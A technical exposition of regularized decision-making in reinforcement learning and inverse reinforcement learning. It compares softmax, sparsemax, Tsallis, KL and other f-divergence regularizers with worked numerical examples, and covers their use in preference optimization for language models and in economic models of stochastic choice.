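The main argument for sparse policies is that softmax can put a lot of probability on bad actions when the action set is large. Each bad action gets only a little, but the total grows with the number of bad actions. Suppose one action is worth 2 and n others are worth 0, with λ = 1. The good action's softmax probability is e²/(e² + n). Under sparsemax, the good action has probability 1 for any n, because its lead of 2 exceeds λ.

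| Number of other actions | Softmax: probability of the good action | Softmax: expected value | Sparsemax: probability of the good action | Sparsemax: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0073 | 0.015 | 1 | 2 |

With 1,000 alternatives, the softmax agent takes the good action about once in 136 decisions. Large action sets are common in robotics, where researchers often divide a continuous range of movements into many small steps. The sparse agent also spreads probability across the alternatives when the good action's lead is less than λ, but the effect is much weaker. If the good action is worth only 0.5, sparsemax gives it probability 0.5005 with 1,000 alternatives, compared with 0.0016 under softmax.

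Lee and colleagues (2017) proved bounds that quantify this contrast. Regularization lowers the sparse agent's ordinary return by at most λ(|A| − 1)/(2|A|(1 − γ)), which stays below λ/(2(1 − γ)) however many actions there are. The corresponding softmax bound grows with log |A|. In *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern for a planning method that simulates possible futures. Their bound on the value lost during planning depends mainly on the number of actions for Shannon entropy and on the size of the support for Tsallis entropy. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of simulations, so they do not show that the average loss per simulation goes to zero.

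Lowering λ can also concentrate a softmax policy. For the good action to get 99 percent of the probability, λ must be 0.29 with 10 alternatives and 0.17 with 1,000. The right λ therefore depends on the number of irrelevant actions. Lowering λ also sharpens the agent's choices among good actions.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the number of actions can affect the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator takes the good action 99 percent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the alternatives. At λ = 1, an analyst who assumes softmax infers a value gap of 6.9 if there are 10 alternatives and 11.5 if there are 1,000. Dividing the same range of bad movements more finely would therefore raise the estimate. Under sparsemax, the inferred gap is about 0.99 in both cases.

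Sparsity can be a drawback for an agent that is still learning, because it may stop trying an action that it has undervalued. The evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues (2017) compared 28 learning algorithms on two simulated control tasks, with three runs each. On one task, balancing a pendulum, four of the five best algorithms explored with sparsemax. But Lee and colleagues (2019) warned that q = 2 can lead to too little exploration and so to a suboptimal policy, and reported that the best q varies by task.

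### The maximum causal Tsallis entropy problem

So far the reward has come first and the sparse policy has followed from it. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, start from the demonstrations instead. Like Ziebart and colleagues, they look for the most random policy that reproduces the expert's average features, but they measure randomness by Tsallis entropy. If h(s,a) is a list of features of each state-action pair, such as speed or distance from the road's edge, the problem is to maximize

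W(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ½(1 − π(aₜ|sₜ)) ]

subject to E_π[Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ,aₜ)] = E_πE[Σₜ γᵗ h(sₜ,aₜ)], where πE is the expert's policy. The reward does not appear anywhere in this statement.

As a function of the occupancy measure d, the entropy is ½ Σ d(s,a)(1 − d(s,a)/d(s)). Lee and colleagues prove that it is strictly concave over valid occupancy measures, a special case of the later result for any strictly convex Ω. The feature constraints are linear in d, like the flow constraints, so the KKT conditions are both necessary and sufficient for an optimum. Attach a multiplier θ to each feature constraint and a multiplier c(s) to the flow constraint in each state, and weight the entropy by λ. For an action in use, the condition is

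λ( ½ − π(a|s) + ½ Σ_b π(b|s)² ) + θ·h(s,a) + γ E[c(s′)] − c(s) = 0.

We define Q(s,a) = θ·h(s,a) + γ E[c(s′)]. Solving for the probability gives π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/λ − τ, where the threshold τ is the same for every action in the state. The policy is therefore sparsemax, and the multipliers c(s) satisfy the sparse Bellman equation.

Finding the multipliers therefore solves the inverse problem. The weights θ define a reward θ·h(s,a), the c(s) are the state values under that reward, and the policy that matches the expert's features is the optimal policy of the resulting sparse MDP. If the policy for some trial weights shows less of a feature than the expert does, that feature's weight should rise. The paper also builds a learning algorithm, MCTEIL, on this problem and interprets the problem as worst-case prediction under the Brier score.

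The choice of entropy affects both the policy and the reward weight. Suppose an expert makes a single decision among three actions, for which one feature takes the values 2, 1.5 and 0, and the expert's average feature value is 1.875. With λ = 1, maximizing Tsallis entropy gives the policy (0.75, 0.25, 0) and a reward weight of 1, while maximizing Shannon entropy gives (0.768, 0.227, 0.006) and a weight of 2.44. Both policies match the expert's average, but only the Tsallis policy rules out the third action.

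Now suppose the expert always takes the first action, so the average is 2. No finite weight reproduces this average under softmax, because the other actions always keep some probability. Under sparsemax any weight of 2 or more reproduces it, so we cannot tell from the demonstrations which of those weights is the expert's.

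## Penalizing departure from a reference policy

Shannon and Tsallis entropy treat all actions alike, so an agent with no preference among its actions chooses uniformly. Many agents have a default that is not uniform. A driver who has taken the same road to work for years will probably take it again unless another road is clearly better. To model this, we can penalize departure from a reference policy π_ref(a|s), which describes the default behavior. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

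Ω(p) = λ KL(p‖π_ref) = λ Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/π_ref(a) ),

which is zero when p equals the reference and positive otherwise.

To find the optimal policy, define

p*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ_b π_ref(b) exp(Q(b)/λ).

Substituting this into the agent's objective gives

⟨p, Q⟩ − λ KL(p‖π_ref) = λ log Z − λ KL(p‖p*),

an identity that Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, also uses. The last term vanishes only at p = p*, so p* is the optimal policy and λ log Z is the value of the state. The agent multiplies each reference probability by exp(Q/λ) and rescales.

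In the running example, with Q = (2, 1.5, 0) and λ = 1, let the reference be (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Multiplying each reference probability by exp(Q/λ) gives 1.478, 0.896 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum gives the policy (0.497, 0.301, 0.202). The third action's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 because it has the lowest Q, but it is still 2.6 times the probability under softmax. The value of the state is 1.09, which lies between 0.7, the expected value of following the reference, and 2, the value of the best action.

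With a uniform reference, KL(p‖π_ref) = log |A| − H(p), so the KL penalty differs from Shannon entropy regularization only by the constant λ log |A|, and the policy is softmax. The constant matters if some states have more actions than others, because an entropy bonus attracts the agent to states with many actions, whereas a KL penalty with a uniform reference does not.

As the penalty strength λ grows, the agent's policy approaches the reference policy instead of the uniform policy. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* derives the same policy formula for sequential problems with average reward, along with a Bellman equation whose smoothed maximum weights each action by its reference probability.

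### What the reference can stand for

The reference may be a habit, as with the driver, or a previous controller. Some reinforcement learning algorithms improve a policy in steps and penalize divergence from the previous step's policy, which keeps each change small. In language models, the reference is usually a pretrained model, and the penalty keeps the adjusted model close to it.

The reference can also represent a prior over actions. The policy formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(Q/λ) as the likelihood and the policy as the posterior. According to Ortega, this is actual Bayesian inference only if there is a single joint probability model of actions and some signal in which conditioning on the signal yields exactly the optimal policy. The incentive toward each action is then proportional to the log-ratio of its posterior to its prior probability. Even in this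 special case, the posterior determines the incentives only up to a constant in each context.

Economists have a model in which the agent chooses the reference itself. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, study an agent who does not know the payoffs v of its actions but can learn about them, at a cost, before choosing. The cost is λ times the mutual information between the payoffs and the choice, which is the average KL divergence between the agent's choice probabilities at particular payoffs and its overall choice frequencies P⁰. The optimal choice probabilities are

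P(a|v) = P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ_b P⁰(b) exp(v(b)/λ).

The overall frequencies P⁰ therefore act as the reference policy. The agent sets them to maximize the average of λ log Σₐ P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/λ) over its prior beliefs about the payoffs. If it cannot tell the actions apart in advance, P⁰ is uniform and the result is softmax.

Matějka and McKay give the example of a commuter who knows how long the train takes but not whether the buses are fast. Suppose there is one bus, which is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and λ = 0.5. If the train is worth 0.6, the best reference policy takes the bus with probability 0.31, and the commuter takes it 50 percent of the time when it is fast and 12 percent when it is slow. If the train is worth 0.75, the penalty for finding out about the bus exceeds the gain, so the reference probability of the bus is zero and the commuter never takes it,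 even when it is fast.

In this model, the reference policy depends on the agent's beliefs and on the cost of information, so an analyst who measures it in one environment cannot assume it will be the same in another.

### A baseline over whole trajectories

Inverse reinforcement learning adopted the reference early. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, place it on whole trajectories τ, the sequences of states and actions. Let B(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under a baseline policy, and let f(τ) list the discounted totals of the reward features along it. The method looks for the distribution P that minimizes KL(P‖B) while its average features stay within small tolerances of the demonstrator's. The tolerances allow for the error in estimating averages from a few demonstrations. The solution is

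P(τ) ∝ B(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)),

where the multipliers θ serve as reward weights.

Fitting θ needs the average features under P, and computing them directly would require a model of the environment's dynamics. Boularias and colleagues avoid this with importance sampling. They run a known policy in the environment, record the trajectories, and weight each one by exp(θ·f(τ)) times the ratio of its action probabilities under the baseline to those under the sampling policy. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the weight.

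In three experiments, the learner had ten demonstrations and a varying number of sampled trajectories. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, the relative entropy method did about as well as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a learned dynamics model, and both came close to the expert. On a 50-by-50 grid with random starting points, the model-based method missed the large reward at the goal because its model was inaccurate, while the relative entropy method recovered a reward similar to the true one from ten sampled trajectories. In the third task, catching a ball in a cup, human movements were the demonstrations, and the learned reward led to a 100 percent success rate after 1,000 sampled trajectories. The experiments support learning without a dynamics model, but they do not test whether a non-uniform baseline describes demonstrators better than a uniform one.

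Placing the baseline on trajectories also causes a problem when outcomes are random, because P may not match the environment's dynamics. Suppose a safe action is worth 2, a risky one is worth 4 or 0 with equal chances, and the baseline chooses evenly between them. With λ = 1, a KL penalty on the policy gives each action probability 0.5, since their expected values are equal. The trajectory formula gives the risky action probability 0.79 and implies that it is worth 4 in 98 percent of cases. The problem disappears when the dynamics are deterministic.

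### Separating the reward from the reference

Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) + λ log π_ref(a|s) − V(s).

The observed policy therefore determines only the sum Q + λ log π_ref, up to one constant per state. If the analyst knows the reference, the action values are λ log(π/π_ref) plus that constant. Otherwise, any error in the assumed reference causes an error in the inferred values.

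Suppose a demonstrator's policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and λ = 1. The table shows the action values that four assumed references imply, with the lowest value set to zero.

| Assumed reference | Inferred action values | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (0.92, 0.41, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (2.01, 1.50, 0) | 1, 2, 3 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0) | all equal |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0, 0.18, 0.88) | 3, 2, 1 |

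With the last reference, the demonstrator takes the third action only 20 percent of the time, but that is twice as often as the reference policy does, so the third action must be the best. In fact, any action values Q are consistent with the observed policy π if π_ref is proportional to π exp(−Q/λ). More data on the same behavior cannot show which reference and values are correct. However, the error in the inferred values is easy to bound. Understating an action's reference probability by a factor of two, relative to the other actions, raises its inferred value by λ log 2, or about 0.69λ.

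The same confounding arises in sequential problems. A KL-regularized agent with reward r behaves exactly like a Shannon-regularized agent with reward r + λ log π_ref. In the two-state example, where only staying in B gives a reward, suppose the agent has a habit of staying put, represented by a reference policy that stays with probability 0.9 in both states. At λ = 1, it moves from A to B with probability 0.53, compared with 0.67 under Shannon entropy. An analyst who assumes Shannon entropy can fit this behavior perfectly by lowering the reward for moving, relative to staying, by 2.20 from its true value. The fitted reward predicts well while the habit lasts. If the habit fades and the reference becomes uniform, the agent will move from A to B with probability 0.67, but the analyst will still predict 0.53.

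The analyst needs other information about the reference to separate the two. The developer of a language model has it, since they can compute the pretrained model's probabilities. For people, an experiment based on Matějka and McKay's model could provide it. In situations where two actions lead to the same consequence, such as receiving a mug, their values are equal, so the ratio of their choice probabilities is the ratio of their reference probabilities. The analyst can measure that ratio, then infer the relative values of different consequences from situations where the two actions lead to different ones. This works only if the reference is the same in all the situations compared. It is the same in the rational inattention model because the agent sets the reference before learning which situation it is in.

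### When the reference rules an action out

With a KL penalty, the agent's policy has exactly the same support as the reference. If the reference gives every action positive probability, the policy does too, because the penalty is steep near zero probability. If the reference gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it, however valuable it is, because any use of it would make the penalty infinite.

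When the reference policy gives an action zero probability, λ log(π/π_ref) becomes the logarithm of 0/0, so the behavior is consistent with any value for that action, from minus to plus infinity. A zero probability under sparsemax is more informative because it puts an upper limit on the action's value. If the demonstrator even once takes an action that the assumed reference excludes, no reward can explain the data. An analyst who estimates the reference from a finite record should therefore avoid assigning unobserved actions zero probability. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* assumes that the reference has full support.

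### Other divergences from the reference

The KL divergence belongs to the family of f-divergences,

D_f(p‖π_ref) = Σₐ π_ref(a) f( p(a)/π_ref(a) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. KL is the case f(u) = u log u. For Ω = λD_f, the optimality conditions from the general theory become

Q(a) = λ f′( p(a)/π_ref(a) ) + μ − ν(a),

with the same multipliers μ and ν(a) as before. For actions in use, ν(a) is zero and we can solve for the policy, p(a) = π_ref(a) (f′)⁻¹((Q(a) − μ)/λ). *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) builds policies for reinforcement learning from this formula.

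To recover values from a policy, we would like to drop ν(a) and write Q(a) = λ f′(p(a)/π_ref(a)) + c, with the same constant c for every action. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Reverse KL* that this is valid when the reference gives every action positive probability, f′ is invertible, and f′(x) goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero. The last condition makes the penalty so steep near zero that the optimal policy gives every action positive probability, so every ν(a) is zero.

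The table applies the formula to the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with a uniform reference and λ = 1, again setting the lowest value to zero.

| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | Limit of f′ at zero | Inferred action values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖π_ref) | u log u | log u + 1 | −∞ | (0.92, 0.41, 0) |
| KL(π_ref‖p) | −log u | −1/u | −∞ | (1.00, 0.56, 0) |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞ | (0.47, 0.23, 0) |
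| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | −1 | (0.90, 0.30, 0) |
| Chi-squared plus KL | ½(u − 1)² + u log u | u + log u | −∞ | (1.82, 0.71, 0) |

All five divergences rank the actions in the same order because f′ is increasing, so a higher ratio of policy to reference always means a higher value. The ranking therefore depends on the reference, and the choice of f changes only the spacing between values. A different λ would remove the differences in spacing that are only a matter of scale, but others would remain. For example, the gap between the first and second actions is twice the gap between the second and third with chi-squared, but the smaller of the two with KL(π_ref‖p).

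The chi-squared divergence fails the condition at zero. With a uniform reference it is a rescaled Tsallis regularizer with q = 2, so it produces sparse policies. In the running example with reference (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and λ = 0.5, the chi-squared policy is (0.6, 0.4, 0), even though the reference favors the third action. Applying the reward formula anyway would give the correct gap of 0.5 between the first two actions but overstate the third action's value by 0.5, the size of the missing ν. An analyst can conclude only that the third action's value is no higher than the formula's result. Total variation, with f(u) = ½|u − 1|, fails for a different reason. Its f′ takes only two values, so an analyst cannot infer from the policy how much better one action is than another.

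### Preference optimization in language models

Developers now use the reward formula to train language models. Here a prompt is the state, a whole response is the action, and the data are human judgments about which of two responses is better. These judgments are commonly assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces r with λ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the judgments instead of first fitting a reward and then optimizing a policy for it.

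Wang and colleagues' f-DPO extends this to other divergences by replacing the logarithm with f′. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a dataset of human preferences. KL(p‖π_ref) gave the highest accuracy, 67.2 percent, and the least varied responses. KL(π_ref‖p) gave the most varied responses but only 54.3 percent accuracy. Jensen–Shannon came close to the best accuracy with slightly more variety, and it did better than KL(p‖π_ref) when GPT-4 judged the responses to a separate set of questions. The models were small, so the ordering may not hold for current ones.

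Later work uses chi-squared for a different reason. A reward fitted to human judgments is reliable only for responses like those in the data, and a policy that moves too far from the reference can exploit the reward's errors. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. If rewards range over an interval of length R, a KL-regularized policy can make a response up to about exp(R/λ) times as likely as the reference does. Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + R/λ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes chi-squared as the more aggressive penalty.

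The reward formula fails with chi-squared alone, so Huang and colleagues add chi-squared to the KL penalty, which gives f′(u) = u + log u. The KL term keeps every probability positive. Their theoretical guarantees are the same for any KL weight above zero and up to one, relative to chi-squared. In the running example at λ = 0.5, the combined penalty gives the policy (0.469, 0.336, 0.195), whereas chi-squared alone excluded the third action. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same combination in a variant of its method for learning from numerical ratings as well as comparisons.

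The combined penalty changes the inferred reward most for responses that the policy makes much more likely than the reference does. If one response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and another is equally likely under both, the KL formula implies that the first response's reward is 2.3λ higher, while the combined formula implies that it is 11.3λ higher.

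## What each regularizer assumes about a demonstrator's mistakes

Each regularizer is a hypothesis about how often the demonstrator makes mistakes. If it applies the same function to each probability and sums the results, an action's probability depends only on the difference between its value and the multiplier μ. The shape of that dependence determines how quickly mistakes become rarer as they become more serious.

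Under Shannon entropy the decline is exponential. Under Tsallis entropy with q = 2, it is a straight line that reaches zero. A much slower decline comes from the log barrier,

Ω(p) = −λ Σₐ log p(a),

whose derivative −λ/p(a) becomes infinite at zero, so it is steep. Its policy is p(a) = λ/(μ − Q(a)), so doubling the distance between an action's value and μ only halves the action's probability. The log barrier extends the Tsallis policy formula to q = 0. The table compares the laws on the running example.

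| Regularizer | Probability of action a | Policy for Q = (2, 1.5, 0), λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | λ/(μ − Q(a)) | (0.422, 0.349, 0.229) |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 4λ²/(μ − Q(a))² | (0.482, 0.350, 0.168) |
| Shannon | proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ) | (0.574, 0.348, 0.078) |
| Tsallis, q = 1.5 | (Q(a) − μ)²/(4λ²) above μ, zero below | (0.674, 0.326, 0) |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | (Q(a) − μ)/λ above μ, zero below | (0.750, 0.250, 0) |
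| KL, reference (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | proportional to π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) | (0.497, 0.301, 0.202) |

Some of these differences come from the strength, since λ = 1 allows more randomness under some regularizers than under others. To isolate the shape, take two actions and choose each λ so that the policies respond equally to a very small gap in value. This gives λ = 0.5 for the log barrier, 1 for Shannon and 2 for sparsemax. The worse action then has these probabilities:

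| Gap in value | Log barrier | Shannon | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.378 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0 |

The three hypotheses are nearly the same for small mistakes but differ enormously for large ones, and so do the rewards we infer from them. If a demonstrator takes the worse action 25 percent of the time, the log barrier implies a gap of 1.33, Shannon 1.10 and sparsemax 1.00. At 1 percent, the gaps are 49.5, 4.6 and 1.96. The regularizer therefore matters most for rare actions, for which we also have the least data.

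### Costly care and noisy payoffs

Economists study the one-state version of this model under the name additive perturbed utility. The agent chooses probabilities over a menu of options to maximize expected utility minus a convex penalty c(p) on each option's probability. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) shows which choice data fit the model. If every probability is positive and the data include all menus of two and three options, the data fit if and only if some increasing function f makes the ratio f(P(x))/f(P(y)) the same in every menu that contains both x and y. One such f is f(p) = p for Shannon entropy and f(p) = exp(−1/p) for the log barrier.

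Larger menus make the log-barrier agent less discriminating and the sparsemax agent more so, while the softmax agent is unaffected. Suppose one option is worth 0.5 and every other option 0, with λ = 1. With a single alternative, the better option is 1.28 times as likely to be chosen as the alternative under the log barrier, 1.65 times under softmax and 3 times under sparsemax. With ten alternatives, it is 1.05, 1.65 and 12 times as likely as any one of them. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that the log-barrier pattern suits an agent with limited attention, which takes less care over options it probably won't choose.

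The cost c may represent the effort of avoiding slips, which the agent weighs against the harm of an error. Or the agent may randomize deliberately. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which subjects faced the same choice several times in a row and knew that it would repeat. A large majority picked different options, and 29 percent paid for a coin flip. Many explained that they did not know which option was best and did not want to commit to one. Treating such choices as slips would misdescribe them, even if the regularizer fits their frequencies.

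The main alternative is random utility, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest sum of Q(a) and a hidden payoff shock. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that, for any such agent, some regularizer gives the same choice probabilities if the shocks have a positive density everywhere and the probabilities vary smoothly with Q. The regularizer is always steep, because such shocks give every action some chance of having the highest sum.

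Not every regularizer corresponds to a random-utility model. Under random utility, when option z improves, option w loses probability only from the cases where w was best and z now beats it. If a third option y also becomes more attractive, w is best in fewer cases, so the same improvement in z cannot reduce w's probability by more than before. Hofbauer and Sandholm express conditions of this kind as a test on the signs of derivatives, and prove that the log barrier has no random-utility interpretation with four or more actions.

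An example from Fudenberg and colleagues shows the violation. The options w, x, y and z are worth −1, 3, 0 and 0, and the regularizer is the log barrier with λ = 1. Adding z to the menu {w, x} lowers the probability of w by 0.0139, while adding z to {w, x, y} lowers it by 0.0159. No distribution of shocks can make the second drop larger than the first.

The other regularizers divide as follows:

- Shannon entropy has a random-utility reading, with independent extreme value shocks. So does the KL penalty, if we add λ log π_ref(a) to each action's payoff.
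- Tsallis entropies with q below 1 fail the derivative test in the same way as the log barrier, when one of four actions takes nearly all the probability.
- Sparsemax has a reading with two actions, where the difference between the shocks is uniform between −λ and λ. With four, it can fail. For values (0, 0, 0, −0.3) and λ = 1, raising the second value by 0.05 costs the first action 0.0125 in probability. If the third value is 0.2 instead, the fourth action drops out and the same rise costs the first action 0.0167.

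Some random-utility models also fall outside the family of separable regularizers. Fudenberg and colleagues give an example with independent normal shocks, where good options are worth 1.13 and bad ones 0. When the menu changes from two good options and one bad to one good and six bad, a good option's probability rises from 0.4526 to 0.4574, but a bad option's falls from 0.0949 to 0.0904. A separable regularizer cannot produce this pattern, because a change of menu affects the remaining options only through μ, which moves all their probabilities in the same direction.

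### Irrelevant alternatives and overlapping routes

Under softmax, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ), whatever other actions are available. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Hofbauer and Sandholm show that if each action's probability is proportional to some increasing function of its own value, only softmax, the policy that Shannon entropy regularization produces, is consistent with either a steep regularizer or random utility.

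IIA gives odd results when alternatives resemble each other. Suppose an agent chooses between options worth 2 and 1.5, and we add an exact copy of the second. At λ = 1, the total probability of the second option and its copy rises from 38 to 55 percent under softmax. Other separable regularizers relax IIA but have the same problem, because they also ignore similarity. The total rises from 25 to 33 percent under sparsemax and from 44 to 63 percent under the log barrier. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) criticizes both softmax and additive perturbed utility for ignoring how differentiated the options are.

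In sequential problems, the difficulty affects whole routes. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, softmax with λ = 1 gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) consider three routes, each with a total reward of −5. One is a separate road, and the other two share a stretch worth −4 before splitting into two links worth −1 each. Softmax gives each route a probability of 1/3. But if the links are very short, a driver would see the overlapping routes as practically the same road, so probabilities near 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are more plausible.

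The extra probability comes from the entropy bonus. At the split, the agent can randomize between two equal links, which adds log 2 to the value of the shared road. The shared road therefore has value −5 + log 2 and the separate road −5, so the agent takes the shared road twice as often as the separate road.

Mai and colleagues replace the causal entropy with

E[ −Σₜ ln G(π(aₜ|sₜ)|sₜ) ], where G(p|s) = e^ν(s) p^μ(s).

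(In this model μ(s) and ν(s) are parameters, unrelated to the multipliers in the optimality conditions.) Setting the multiplier on the reward to 1, the solution works backward from the final step:

Y(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ln G(Z(s′)|s′)],

Z(s,a) = G⁻¹(e^Y(s,a)|s), Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s,a), π(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s).

With ν(s) = 0, ln G(Z(s)|s) equals μ(s) log Σₐ exp(Y(s,a)/μ(s)), the usual smoothed maximum, and the policy is a softmax with strength μ(s). The model is therefore Shannon regularization whose strength varies by state. The parameter ν(s) adds nothing useful, because in the entropy it acts as a fixed penalty for visiting s, which the reward could include, and it cancels out of the recursion. The proof of the recursion assumes that G(p₁p₂) = G(p₁)G(p₂), which is true only when ν(s) = 0, as it is in the paper's example and experiments.

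In the three-route example, the separate road now has probability 1/(1 + 2^μ), where μ is the strength at the split. The probability is 1/3 at μ = 1 and 0.41 at μ = 0.5, and it approaches 1/2 as μ goes to zero. The model also relaxes IIA between routes. At μ = 0.5, raising the reward of one short link from −4 to 0 reduces the odds of taking the other overlapping route rather than the separate road from about 1 to 0.35. Under ordinary softmax, the odds would stay at 1.

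However, lowering the strength at the split also makes the driver very sensitive to differences between the links. At μ = 0.1, a difference of only 0.2 in reward makes one link 7.4 times as likely as the other. A KL penalty with a uniform reference in each state avoids this. At λ = 1, the same difference makes one link only 1.2 times as likely as the other. When the links are equal, the probabilities are exactly 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because having two links to choose from no longer adds a bonus. But the KL penalty would give these probabilities even if the shared stretch were very short, whereas Mai and colleagues can let the strength depend on the amount of overlap.

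They tested the model on 1,832 trips by taxi drivers in a network of 7,288 road links. The reward depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant, and μ(s) depended on the numbers of incoming and outgoing links and a measure of overlap. They trained on 80 percent of the trips. On the rest, the log-likelihood improved from −566.4 with the standard model to −523.4. The most likely route between a trip's start and end matched 89.3 percent of the driver's actual route on average, compared with 87.6 percent with the standard model. The gain on unseen trips suggests that the strength does vary between states, but the test does not separate the effect of overlap from that of the number of links.

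Their other test used 200 simulated trajectories on a 5-by-5 grid where moves succeeded 80 percent of the time. The test log-likelihood rose from −533.1 to −241.9, and the recovered rewards were closer to the true ones, which were −10 everywhere except at the goal. The accuracy of the most likely path did not change. Because the trajectories came from an optimal policy without a regularizer, this result shows that the model is flexible but provides little evidence about how people make mistakes.

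### Randomizing against an adversary

Randomness can also be a sensible precaution for an agent that does not fully trust its own estimate of the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive this reading from convex duality. Because Ω is itself the conjugate of Ω*, we can write the agent's problem in one state as

max_p min_Δ { ⟨p, Q − Δ⟩ + Ω*(Δ) }.

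An imagined adversary subtracts Δ(a) from the value of each action, and the term Ω*(Δ) limits what it can do. For a KL penalty, the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

Σₐ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

The adversary therefore has to raise some values to lower others. Its most damaging choice against a policy p is Δ(a) = λ log(p(a)/π_ref(a)), which lowers the value of actions the agent takes more often than the reference does.

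In the running example with a uniform reference and λ = 1, the worst perturbation lowers the first two values by 0.544 and 0.044 and raises the third by 1.456. All three actions are then worth 1.456, so the agent is indifferent among them. The softmax policy guarantees an expected value of 1.456 against every allowed perturbation. Always taking the first action guarantees only 0.90, because the adversary can concentrate the perturbation on that action.

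The regularizer determines which perturbations the agent guards against. If we replace the KL penalty with ½(Σₐ p(a)² − 1/3), which leads to sparsemax, the worst perturbation makes the first two actions worth 1.73 each. To stay within its limits, the adversary now has to raise the third action's value only to 0.48. The agent can safely ignore the third action because it is still worth much less than the other two.

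Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, instead start from a set of possible rewards and derive the regularizer from it. If the reward vector in a state can be off by any vector of length up to α, the regularizer is α times the Euclidean length of p. With α = 1, the running example gives (0.689, 0.311, 0), so this simple model of reward uncertainty also leads to a sparse policy.

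The constant in the regularizer affects this interpretation but not the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that with Shannon entropy in place of the KL penalty, the worst-case perturbations only raise rewards. They argue that divergences explain robustness more naturally, because the agent then also guards against losses. Fudenberg and colleagues interpret the raised rewards as fear of regret, where the agent worries that an option it rarely chooses will turn out to carry a large bonus. The feared bonus is −λ log p(a) for Shannon entropy and λ/p(a) for the log barrier. The log-barrier agent keeps using bad actions because the bonus it fears missing grows so quickly as p(a) falls.

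Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) stress in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that the argument covers uncertainty about rewards but not about how the world responds to actions. Guarding against uncertain transitions adds a term that depends on the agent's state values as well as its policy. Such an agent may be more cautious where it expects more future reward, and no fixed Ω(π) can represent this.

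### Errors outside the model

A regularized agent computes the correct action values and then randomizes its choice of action. Except for the KL penalty, every regularizer in the first table gives a better action at least as much probability as a worse one. The model therefore cannot represent a demonstrator who is consistently wrong, and the analyst will attribute that demonstrator's errors to the reward.

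Short-sighted planning is an example of a mistake that changing Ω cannot reveal. In the two-state example, only staying in B gives a reward, and γ = 0.9. Suppose a demonstrator considers only the immediate reward and follows softmax with λ = 1. In A it stays or moves with equal probability, and in B it stays 73 percent of the time. An analyst knows the rewards for staying but not those for moving, and assumes the demonstrator plans ahead with γ = 0.9. The behavior then fits perfectly if moving to B has a reward of −5.58 and moving back to A has a reward of 5.58, although both rewards are actually zero. A different Ω would only change these two inferred values.

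False beliefs have the same effect. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed will take a long detour every day, and an analyst who knows the bridge is open will infer that the driver dislikes it. To avoid this, the analyst must model what the driver believes about the transitions. Rawat and Rust describe both inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics as assuming that people maximize expected reward given their beliefs, so the assumed beliefs are part of the hypothesis.

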